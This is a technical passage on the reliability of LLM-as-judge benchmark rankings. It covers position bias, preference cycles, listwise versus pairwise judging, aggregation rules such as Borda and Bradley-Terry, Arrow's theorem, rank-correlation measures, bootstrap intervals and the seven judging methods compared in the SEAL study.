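In their Sage study, Feng and colleagues ran three judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if swapping the answers did not exactly reverse the verdict, so a change from a win to a tie also counted.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.2% |

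Some of this inconsistency is random, since a judge may also change its verdict when the same prompt runs twice. But Llama's rate of 76.2% is too high for random variation alone, so position must also affect its verdicts. A judge that ignored the order and picked one of the three verdicts at random would be inconsistent on 67% of pairs, and any real preference between the answers would lower that figure.

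Newer judges are more consistent, but their consistency depends heavily on how different the answers are. The main Sage tests use 650 questions with six answers each, giving 15 pairs and 30 calls per question. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different strength. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. For GPT-5 Chat, the rates were 14.3% and 43.6%. If nearly all the candidate models solve GSM8K, their answers probably form pairs more like those in the hard set.

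Graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions were also inconsistent, with rates of 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones. The comparison with the language models is rough because different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the students' rates also include disagreement between people.

An inconsistency rate doesn't show which position has the advantage. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won most verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 of 29, which is within the range of chance. A tester therefore can't assume that the bias measured in one judge applies to another.

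Some inconsistency seems to arise because the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. The evidence on written reasoning is less clear. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that it reduced position bias, while Wang and colleagues found that it made severe position bias more common.

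Feng and colleagues also checked whether each judge's pairwise verdicts matched the order implied by the scores it had given the answers separately. GPT-5 Chat had the highest agreement, at only 77.7% on the easy set and 41.5% on the hard one. Tied scores may explain some of the mismatch, but switching from pointwise to pairwise judging can clearly change many verdicts, even with the same judge and answers.

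### Correcting a ranking for position

Judging each pair in both orders gives each answer the favoured place once, but this cancels only part of the effect of position bias, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR*. For example, a biased judge might pick the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer is then improved enough that an unbiased judge would choose it 60% of the time, the biased judge chooses it about 93% of the time when it comes first and 14% when it comes second. The average is about 54%, so the better answer still wins but loses most of its lead.

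For small differences in quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity shrinks by a factor of about

1 − D²,

where D is the share of first picks minus the share of second picks when the answers are equally good. In this example D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36.

OSCAR, the method that gives the paper its name, estimates the position bias and the candidates' quality together. It models the chance that judge k prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b as

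P = σ(γₖ(sₐ − s_b) + βₖ + other terms).

Here sₐ and s_b are the quality scores of the two candidates, γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and βₖ is its bias toward the first position. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. The other terms adjust for answer length and for any bias the judge has toward models from its own family.

Without a position term, the calculation counts position bias as an inability to tell good answers from bad ones. In an extreme case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. Most judges are much less affected. On one dataset, the typical judge kept 93% of its sensitivity after averaging both orders, although Llama 4 Scout kept only 54%.

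On MT-Bench, adding the position term moved GPT-4 ahead of Anthropic's claude-v1 to first place in the ranking from 20 judges' combined verdicts. The order of all six candidates then matched the order from 1,689 human votes. This was a single swap in a small pool, so it is modest evidence that the correction improves rankings. The evidence that position affects verdicts is much stronger. Adding the position term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23% across four datasets with 65,208 verdicts in total.

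If one judge sees every pair in both orders, the loss of sensitivity should mainly narrow the gaps between models without changing their ranking. It can change the ranking when a tester combines judges with different amounts of bias, or when some models appear first more often than others.

### Cycles and the choice of baseline

A judge that compares answers in pairs can prefer model A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, and no ranking fits all three verdicts. Such a cycle could arise if the judge chooses A over B mainly for completeness, B over C mainly for clarity, and C over A mainly for accuracy. Scoring each answer separately avoids cycles because scores always produce an order, possibly with ties.

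A cycle makes the ranking depend on which model serves as the baseline. These are the rankings that the same three verdicts produce:

| Baseline | Beats the baseline | Loses to the baseline | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | C, A, B |
| B | A | C | A, B, C |
| C | B | A | B, C, A |

Each model comes first once. If the tester counts wins over all three pairs instead, every model has one win and they tie.

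Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often such cycles occur on AlpacaEval's instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the rate was 4.0% for three models of clearly different strength and 8.5% for three closely matched ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% regardless of the models. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore did not do much better than chance.

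When the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they ranked. The ranking still depended on the baseline because the win rates were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models therefore tie if either of them is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo leads if the baseline is Claude 3 Opus.

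The researchers then used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them. Between two rankings, an average of 61% of the models kept their position. These measures are strict, since a model that moves one place counts the same as one that falls from first to last, but printing exact positions on a leaderboard encourages readers to take them literally.

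Comparing every pair of models removes the dependence on a baseline. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues estimated each model's strength from all its comparisons, Spearman's rho with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.950 to 0.964. This small gain requires many more calls. Adjusting for answer length had a much larger effect, raising the correlation of the fixed-baseline ranking from 0.814 to 0.950.

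Position bias causes some of the cycles. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than putting the answers in random order. Some cycles remained even when all three verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped. Allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles. Written reasoning also increased cycles, although it reduced position bias.

The Sage results suggest that position bias and random variation are a larger problem than cycles for newer judges. For each question, Feng and colleagues calculated how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit one order, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.08 changes on the hard set. Of its 15 pairs per question, 25.0%, or 3.75, were inconsistent after a swap, and each of these needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for cycles among otherwise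 stable verdicts.

### A listwise call with eight answers

In listwise judging, the script shuffles all eight solutions, numbers them 1 to 8 and puts them in one prompt with the clips problem and an instruction to list the numbers from best to worst. The judge might return 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 5, 4, 6. The script checks that every number appears exactly once, then matches each number to its model. It can also convert places to points, with 1 for first place, 6/7 for second and so on down to 0 for last.

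One call thus settles the order of all 28 pairs, but the judge has to consider eight answers at once. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o either to write a verdict on every pair before giving the ranked list or to give the list directly. The direct list was more accurate on all three test sets. On MT-Bench, it agreed with human preferences on 86.8% of pairs, against 83.7% for the list that followed pairwise verdicts. Separate scoring had reached at most 83.6%, and pairwise judging at most 87.3%.

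A strong judge can therefore be almost as accurate with a single list as with many separate comparisons. But the direct list had the most position bias of the listwise methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Why a forced order spreads the scores

A judge that must rank all eight answers without ties has to put one first and one last, even if they are equivalent, so the points for that task always run from 0 to 1. Pointwise grading, or pairwise judging with a tie option, could leave equivalent answers tied.

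Averaging over tasks reduces the spread but doesn't remove it. If a judge ordered eight models' answers to 150 GSM8K problems at random, every model's average would be close to 0.5, but the highest and lowest would typically still be about 0.08 apart. That is more than four times the gap between the highest and lowest native scores of the eight candidates on GSM8K, which is 0.018.

In the SEAL experiment, the listwise gaps on GSM8K were 28.6 times as wide as the native ones. This ratio is hard to interpret because the listwise scale records places in a list, while the native scale records the share of correct answers. Still, random ordering can't account for most of the difference. The judge must have favoured some models on many tasks, but this may be because they reasoned better or because their answers had a more polished layout. Chen, Wu and colleagues warn that a wide spread does not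 make a ranking valid.

### List order and shuffling

The effect of list order can be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked lists of five models' answers 15,000 times. Without position bias, the answer in each position would rank first 20% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. The researchers still shuffled the answers for every call, because a model that was always listed in the best position would have had an advantage on every question.

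Longer lists give the judge more chances to overlook something. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, were concerned that language models make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt, so that a good item there may end up too low. Their remedy, permutation self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Shuffle the list several times and have the model rank each version.
2. For any possible final ranking, count the pairs of items that it puts in the opposite order from each of the model's rankings.
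3. Choose the ranking with the smallest total.

For example, if three shuffles give the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B, the result is A-B-C. It disagrees with the second ranking about A and B and with the third about B and C, and every other order has more than two disagreements in total. The method works because shuffling moves each item in and out of the positions the judge favours, so position errors differ between runs and partly cancel.

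Tang and colleagues tested the method with 20 shuffles on tasks that have a known correct order, including sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value and putting the scrambled sentences of GSM8K problems back in order. The figures below are Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the model's order is exactly right.

| Model | Expressions, one run | Expressions, 20 shuffles | GSM8K sentences, one run | GSM8K sentences, 20 shuffles |
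|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.347 | 0.529 | 0.467 | 0.653 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.640 | 0.752 | 0.821 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.905 |

Five shuffles of the list achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that 20 did. For eight candidates, five shuffles would take five calls per task, compared with the 28 or 56 needed for full pairwise judging. Making the model's output more random did not help, so the benefit came from changing the order of the list, not just from asking repeatedly.

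These are old models, and Tang and colleagues did not test the method on judging other models' answers. Shuffling also cannot remove biases that don't depend on order. If a judge prefers long answers wherever they appear, the combined ranking will preserve that preference.

### A check that one judge failed

Even with a shuffled list, a ranking is useless if the judge misunderstands the task. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this in MobileForge, a benchmark in which models write mobile apps from screenshots of real ones. The judge ranks images of six models' apps by how closely they match the original design. The researchers add the original screenshot to these images without labeling it. Since it matches the design perfectly, it should rank first. If it doesn't, they discard the ranking and run the call again.

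Wu and colleagues tested possible judges on 33 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the original first almost every time. GPT-5.1 did so in only about 35% of calls. It had usually recognised the original, but reasoned that it "is not an independent candidate" and often ranked it last. They therefore ruled GPT-5.1 out as a judge.

GPT-5.1 could see which image matched but ranked the images for a different purpose, and without the hidden image its lists might have looked normal. The check catches only obvious failures like this one, since a judge can put the original first and still order the six apps badly. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings with human ones in 55 cases. The two agreed on the best app 83.6% of the time, with a Kendall's tau of 0.716 for the whole order.

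In a small comparison of judging methods, Wu and colleagues found position bias in 23.3% of pairwise verdicts. Pairwise judging of five models in both orders on three cases took 60 calls, while listwise judging with three shuffles took nine. The two rankings agreed on the best and worst models but differed in the middle, with a Kendall's tau of 0.667.

The check is harder to apply to GSM8K because a candidate's solution can be as good as the reference solution, so a judge that ranks the reference second may not be wrong.

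### The effect of a third answer

A judge comparing answers in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same judge can't express this cycle when it ranks all three in a list, because a list allows only one order. Listwise judging therefore looks more coherent than pairwise judging, but it may only hide the same uncertainty.

The judge's preference between two answers can also depend on the other answers in the list. For example, a judge shown only a short, correct solution to the clips problem and a longer one with more explanation might prefer the short one because it is direct. If the list also contains six detailed solutions, the short one may look incomplete and drop below the longer one. In pairwise judging, those six solutions aren't in the prompt, so they cannot change the verdict.

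Pairwise results are easier to reuse than listwise ones. Adding a ninth model requires eight new comparisons per task, or 16 if each pair is judged in both orders, and all the old verdicts remain valid. With listwise judging, the judge has to rank all nine answers again and may put the first eight in a different order.

Adding models can still change the pairwise ranking, even though the old verdicts stay the same. Suppose A beats B, and then C and D join the comparison and both beat A but lose to B. A now has one win and B has two, so B moves ahead of A on the leaderboard despite having lost to it.

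## Turning verdicts into a ranking and measuring how far it moves

In the four-model example, the leaderboard ranked models by number of wins, so B overtook A after C and D joined. A different aggregation rule might have left A ahead with the same verdicts.

### Four aggregation rules

The simplest rule is the mean score, the average over tasks that pointwise grading uses. For pairwise judging, the usual rule is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. If the judge compares every pair of N models once on each of T tasks, each model has T(N − 1) comparisons, so

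win rate(m) = (wins + ties/2) / (T(N − 1)).

The Borda count suits listwise judging. Model m, in place r(m, t) on task t, earns one point for each model below it:

Borda(m) = Σ (N − r(m, t)).

The Borda count is a count of wins, since each point stands for a model lower in the list. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note that it ranks models in the same order as the mean win rate. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) points out one weakness, which is that every step in the list counts the same, even if the judge saw a large gap between first and second place and almost none between sixth and seventh.

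The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

A program then finds the strengths that make the judge's verdicts most probable. If e^θ is 3 for one candidate and 1 for another, the first should win 75% of their comparisons.

Unlike the win rate, Bradley-Terry accounts for the strength of the opponents. Suppose a strong model S beats a weak model W 90% of the time. Model X faces only S and wins half of its comparisons, while model Y faces only W and wins 70%. Y has the higher win rate, but Bradley-Terry ranks X above Y. If e^θ is 1 for W, it is 9 for S, 9 for X and about 2.3 for Y. The method therefore predicts that X would win about 79% of comparisons with Y, although the judge never compared them.

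The prediction works because a chain of comparisons connects X to Y through S and W. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method needs such a chain between any two models. If four models were compared only with one another, and the other four were too, the verdicts wouldn't show which group was stronger.

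When every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry always gives the model with more wins the higher strength, so it produces the same order as the win rate. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models build interactive data dashboards, comes close to this case. Its judge gave preferences in 3,325 of the 3,360 possible comparisons between eight models on 120 tasks. Bradley-Terry, the average win rate and a third method with a slightly different probability curve all produced the same ranking. This gives some reassurance about the calculation, but agreement was almost certain because so few comparisons were missing.

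Bradley-Terry is more useful when many matchups are missing. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank 21 LLM judges, treating each test item as an opponent that a judge beats by answering correctly. Because the method accounts for item difficulty, it can place judges that have seen different items on one scale. The ranking stayed stable when the researchers left out some of the results or switched to another rating algorithm.

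### One set of verdicts, two leaders

The mean score and the win rate can disagree even with only two models. Here a judge has scored their answers to five tasks from 1 to 10:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | B |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | B |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | B |
| Mean | 7.6 | 7.0 | |

A has the higher mean score, but B wins four of the five comparisons. Both rankings are valid, since someone who mainly wants to avoid bad failures might choose A, while someone who wants the better answer most of the time would choose B.

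The mean depends heavily on the first task. If the judge had given B a 7 there instead of a 3, B would lead by 7.8 to 7.6. The win rate ignores the size of the gap, so this change would not affect it. Arena-Hard gives the size of the gap some weight. It counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains. If the seven-point gap counts as strong and the one-point gaps as slight, B still leads, but only by four to three.

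Borda points can produce a different leader from direct comparison. Suppose a judge ranks three models on five tasks:

| Place | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | C |
| Third | C | A |

A comes first and B second on three of the five tasks, while B comes first and C second on the other two. First place is worth two points and second place one, so A has 3 × 2 = 6 points, B has 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C has 2. B leads. If the tester removes C, first place is worth one point and second place none, so A leads B by three to two. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether the leaderboard includes C, by far the weakest model.

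Combining the verdicts of several judges can also hide a disagreement. In an example from Yu and colleagues, answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise prefers A with a probability of 62%, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it with a probability of 15%. If each judge supplies a third of the verdicts, A wins about 31% of them and ranks below B. Collecting more verdicts would make this ranking look more certain, but it would still be wrong for someone who needs working code.

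### Arrow's theorem

C's effect on A and B is a small case of a general problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every election. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The theorem covers ordinal rules, which use only the order of the models on each task and ignore the size of the gaps. With at least three models and three tasks, no ordinal rule can always do all of these things:

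- produce a consistent ranking, whatever the orders on the individual tasks;
- put A above B if A ranks above B on every task;
- prevent a single task from deciding every comparison;
- order A and B only by how the tasks rank those two, regardless of other models.

The Borda count and the win rate fail the last condition. Ranking each pair by majority meets it but fails the first, because majorities can form a cycle.

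The mean score avoids the theorem because it isn't ordinal. Adding C to a pointwise leaderboard leaves the averages of A and B unchanged. But the tester has to assume that a point is worth the same on every task. Zhang and Hardt warn that if it isn't, a task with an unusually wide range of scores can dominate the average, much as the first task did in the five-task example.

Fixing the opponents in advance also limits the effect of added models. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, compares each new candidate only with a frozen set of anchor models. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the existing verdicts between anchors and the verdicts from the candidate's comparisons with them. Adding another candidate therefore can't change anyone's score, although using different anchors might.

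These effects also occur on real leaderboards. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven leaderboards based on win rates, then searched for weaker models whose addition would reorder that top group as much as possible. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one model moved by at least half the places available. On most of these leaderboards the top fifth is about five models, so half the available distance is two places. Because the search was for the worst case, a typical addition would probably reorder the group less.

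The rankings were also less stable where the models' order varied more from task to task. The correlation between this variation and instability was 0.61 on the leaderboards based on win rates. It was 0.96 on seven benchmarks that use average scores, including MMLU, where the researchers disturbed the ranking by randomizing some answer labels. This suggests that rankings on saturated benchmarks could be especially unstable under an LLM judge, since the judge is likely to order nearly equal answers differently on each task.

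Gordienko and colleagues looked for the same problems within MMLU's 57 subjects, using accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. In 51 subjects, they found three models that formed a cycle. In 44, adding a model reversed the order of two others. On high school world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. More accurate models are often slower, so a judge's verdicts on similar tasks should conflict less than these metrics do.

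Arrow's theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real rankings may follow a pattern. One such pattern is single-peakedness, where the models fit on a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has one best point and ranks models lower as they get further from it on either side. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. A tester can therefore check whether the rankings follow this pattern before choosing a voting rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) earlier proposed a set of voting rules to replace the mean score on benchmarks with several tasks.

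### Two rankings of eight models

Once there are two rankings, the next step is to measure how far apart they are. A rank shift describes one model, and a correlation summarises the whole leaderboard. These are the GSM8K rankings behind GPT-5's fall from first to seventh in the SEAL experiment of Chen and colleagues:

| Candidate | Fixed rubric | Full pairwise | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
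| GPT-5 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 9 |
| o4-mini-high | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 62 |

Spearman's rho uses the squared differences. With n models and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 62) / (8 × 63) = 0.26.

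Kendall's tau uses pairs of models instead. Eight models form 28 pairs, and each pair is either in the same order in both rankings or reversed. GPT-5 is ahead of six models under the rubric that beat it in the full pairwise ranking, which makes six reversed pairs. Gemini 3 Flash loses its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which adds three more. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls behind Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and o4-mini-high falls behind Qwen3 30B. In total, 12 pairs are reversed and 16 are not, so

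tau = (16 − 12) / 28 = 0.14.

Tau is the easier of the two to interpret. Two of these models picked at random have a 57% chance of appearing in the same order on both leaderboards and a 43% chance of appearing in reversed order. Some papers use the name "tau" for the share of reversed pairs. In Zhang and Hardt's work, for instance, 0 means identical rankings and 1 means opposite ones, so this example would score 0.43.

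The short formula for rho assumes that no two models tie. If two models tie for first, each should get the average rank of 1.5, and the tester should calculate an ordinary correlation between the ranks. A version of tau called tau-b also corrects for ties. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have a native score of 1.00, but the SEAL leaderboard lists them first and second, so any correlation based on those printed places depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

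### What each measure hides

A low correlation can come from many moderate shifts or from one large one. In the GSM8K example, GPT-5 accounts for 36 of the 62 points in Σd² and half of the reversed pairs. For the other seven models, rho is 0.64 and tau is 0.43, so the two protocols produce much more similar rankings of those models than the correlations for all eight suggest.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about which model is best. If two rankings of eight models differ only in the order of the first two, rho is 0.98 and tau is 0.93. Swapping the last two models instead gives the same values, though readers would care much less about that change.

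Top-1 agreement measures only whether both rankings have the same model in first place, so it detects the new winner. It ignores the order of the other models, so two rankings can agree on this measure even if the other seven models are in reverse order, which gives a rho of −0.33. An intermediate measure is whether both rankings have the same top three or top five, in any order.

The largest displacement is the most places any model moves in the ranking. In the example, it is GPT-5's shift of six places, out of a possible seven.

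| Measure | GSM8K example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.26 | whether one model moved far or several moved moderately |
| Kendall's tau | 0.14 | whether the reversed pairs are near the top or the bottom |
| Top-1 agreement | no | every change below first place |
| Largest displacement | 6 places | how many other models moved |

All four measures also ignore the size of the score gaps, so a swap between two models with almost equal scores counts as much as a swap between two with very different scores.

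### What chance alone produces

With only eight models, unrelated rankings often look somewhat similar. If someone shuffled the names at random for each ranking, rho would average 0, but its standard deviation would be

1/√(n − 1) = 1/√7 ≈ 0.38.

The rho of 0.26 in the GSM8K example is therefore well within the range of chance. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives a two-sided 5% threshold of 0.738 for eight items, meaning that two unrelated rankings have at most a 5% chance of a rho that far from zero in either direction. For tau, the standard deviation across unrelated rankings of eight models is about 0.29. Two such rankings have a one-in-eight chance of agreeing on first place.

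Passing the threshold is only weak evidence of agreement. Suppose the leading model falls to fifth and the four models behind it each move up one place. The squared rank differences add up to 16 + 4 = 20, so rho is 0.76, which is still high enough to reject the hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated.

A rho below 0.74 doesn't show that the rankings are unrelated, because eight models provide little evidence either way. If the models are almost equal, even two careful protocols could rank them very differently. The correlation therefore has to be read together with the uncertainty in each ranking.

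### Resampling the tasks

Part of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which the bootstrap can estimate without new ones. For GSM8K, a program draws 150 tasks at random from the existing 150, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the ranking. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ranks gives an interval for its position.

To compute an interval for the shift between two protocols, the program has to use the same drawn tasks for both. Otherwise, some of the apparent shift would come from differences between the tasks.

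The bootstrap also shows which neighbours on a leaderboard are too close to separate. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, drew 20,000 samples and counted how often the higher-ranked model in each neighbouring pair stayed ahead. A pair counted as indistinguishable if that model stayed ahead in less than 95% of samples. Each sample used one randomly chosen judge run per task, so the result includes variation between the judge's runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and ten candidates, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable, depending on the benchmark. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of tasks, so a perfectly consistent judge would have had much the same problem.

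If A beats B on 80 of 150 tasks and loses on the other 70, A stays ahead in only about 77% of samples. To reach 95%, A would need to win about 86 tasks. However, the test covers only one pair at a time, and first place may be clearly better than third even though neither can be distinguished from second.

*DashArena* uses a related method that draws a smaller set of tasks without repeating any. The average tau between the resulting ranking and the full one rose from 0.81 with 25 tasks to 0.87 with 50 and 0.95 with 100. The last figure overstates the leaderboard's stability because those 100 tasks are most of the 120 used for the full ranking. The bootstrap avoids this problem by keeping the sample at its original size.

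Neither method can reveal a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, so the interval may be narrow around the wrong position.

### Comparing a shift with an unchanged rerun

An LLM judge can change its verdict when the same prompt runs again, even at temperature zero (temperature controls randomness in the output). Ayyagari suspects small rounding differences on shared servers, among other causes, but did not test them. Yorke ran one unchanged setup three times, and the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. If the second run had used a new prompt, the four-place rise might have looked like an effect of the prompt.

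The solution is to run each protocol at least twice and measure how much it disagrees with itself. For individual verdicts, Yorke calls this test-retest disagreement and subtracts it from the disagreement between setups:

excess = D(X, Y) − ½ × (D(X, X′) + D(Y, Y′)).

D is the share of tasks on which the outcome differs between two runs, and X′ and Y′ are unchanged reruns of setups X and Y. If X and Y differ on 30% of tasks, and their own reruns differ on 22% and 18%, an average of 20%, the excess is 10 percentage points, so the change of setup explains only a third of the raw disagreement.

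Both setups need a rerun because one may be much more consistent than the other. If both give the same mix of outcomes on each task, the excess should be about zero. It can still be positive if their verdicts are similar but one setup varies less, so a positive excess doesn't always mean that the judge's preferences have changed.

The same comparison works for rankings. If two protocols have a rho of 0.80 with each other, and each has a rho of about 0.82 with its own rerun, switching protocols changes the ranking little more than rerunning does. If the reruns agree at 0.98, the same 0.80 reflects a real shift. An unchanged rerun also shows whether the individual verdicts behind a stable leaderboard are stable, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

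Chen and colleagues reran only their own adaptive bracket, and only on HumanEval, so they provide no rerun for GPT-5's drop on GSM8K. GPT-5's tiny lead under the fixed rubric could easily disappear in a second run. Its seventh place under full pairwise judging is more secure, since it is 0.040 behind sixth place and 0.134 ahead of eighth. The drop is probably due more to how little the rubric separated the models than to pairwise judging overturning a clear first place.

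### Why a wider spread isn't a better ranking

If the trouble is that scores are too close together, a protocol that spreads them out may seem better. Chen and colleagues measure this with resolution gain, the average score gap between models under a judging protocol divided by the average gap under the native metric:

resolution gain = mean |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| / mean |Nᵢ − Nⱼ|.

S is the score under the judging protocol, N is the native score, and both averages cover every pair of models. A gain of 5 means the judge's scores are, on average, five times as far apart as the native ones.

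On GSM8K, the average native gap is only about 0.007, so almost any other scoring method gets a large gain. The fixed rubric's gain is 5.72, but most of that comes from one model, Qwen3 235B, which scored far below the rest. Without it, the gain falls to about 0.3, which means the rubric separated the other seven models less than native scoring did. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 30.07 for full pairwise judging, but the scores on their leaderboard give about 10.

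A program can also achieve a large resolution gain without reading any answers. One that listed the eight models alphabetically on every task, with scores evenly spaced from 1 down to 0, would have a gain of about 59 on GSM8K, twice that of the listwise judge. Spread is therefore no evidence of validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to.

Dividing each gap by its standard error would be more informative, because it would show whether the gap is larger than the noise. The alphabetical ranking would also pass this test because it never changes, even though it has nothing to do with arithmetic. To find out whether a judge's ranking has anything to do with arithmetic, a tester needs evidence from outside the judge's scores, such as expert grades or answers with known flaws.

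## The same answers ranked by seven methods on four benchmarks

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance and City University of Hong Kong published SEAL, a study of whether better grading could make saturated benchmarks useful again. For each of HumanEval, GSM8K, MMLU and BFCL, they chose eight models from a public leaderboard, stored the models' answers and ranked the models in seven ways. Every judging method used the same stored answers, so if a model changes places between two of the judged rankings, the cause is the protocol or chance variation in the judge's verdicts.

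### Seven methods and one judge

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did all the judging. These are the seven methods, with the number of calls per task and the estimated cost of ranking the eight models on all 162 HumanEval problems:

| Method | How it ranks the models | Calls per task | Cost on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native metric | the benchmark's own score | 0 | – |
| Listwise | one ranked list of all eight answers | 1 | $6.74 |
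| Pointwise | a separate score for each answer | 8 | $17.10 |
| Fixed rubric | the same, with a rubric written beforehand | 8 | $25.46 |
| Plain bracket | a knockout tournament with a fixed checklist | 8 | $47.62 |
| SEAL | a knockout tournament with a growing checklist | 11.9 | $58.67 |
| Full pairwise | a comparison of every pair | 28 | $173.79 |

FlatBrk is the study's label for the plain bracket. It is a form of pairwise judging and, despite the name, has little in common with grading by a flat rubric.

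The costs assume $2 per million input tokens and $17 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A listwise call contains eight programs, so it is longer than a pointwise call, at about 6,200 tokens against 3,700. But it replaces eight pointwise calls, which makes listwise judging by far the cheapest of the six judging methods.

All the methods use the same broad criteria, which Chen and colleagues call principles. Full pairwise judging, the plain bracket and SEAL also share one prompt and start from the same checklist. Full pairwise judging and the plain bracket therefore differ only in which pairs the judge compares and how the verdicts become a ranking.

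### How SEAL ranks the answers to one task

SEAL combines a quick listwise pass with a bracket, and makes the criteria more detailed as the tournament goes on:

1. The judge sees all eight answers and sorts them into a few tiers. Equivalent answers should go into the same tier.
2. A program uses the tiers to draw the bracket, so that answers that look strong don't meet in the first round.
3. In each match, the judge votes "left", "right" or "tie" on every principle and every checklist item, and states its confidence in each vote.
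4. After a round, GPT-5.5 acts as a "meta-judge". It doesn't score any answers. Instead, it looks at a match that a strong answer narrowly lost and writes one new checklist item describing the difference.
5. When the bracket is finished, the program turns it into a ranking of all eight answers. Answers that went out in the same round are ordered by their vote margins.
6. The program converts the places on each task to Borda points and averages them over the benchmark.

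A new checklist item must belong to one of the fixed principles, must not repeat an existing item and must not add a requirement that the task doesn't contain. The meta-judge must also write two short examples, one showing the better behaviour and one showing the weaker.

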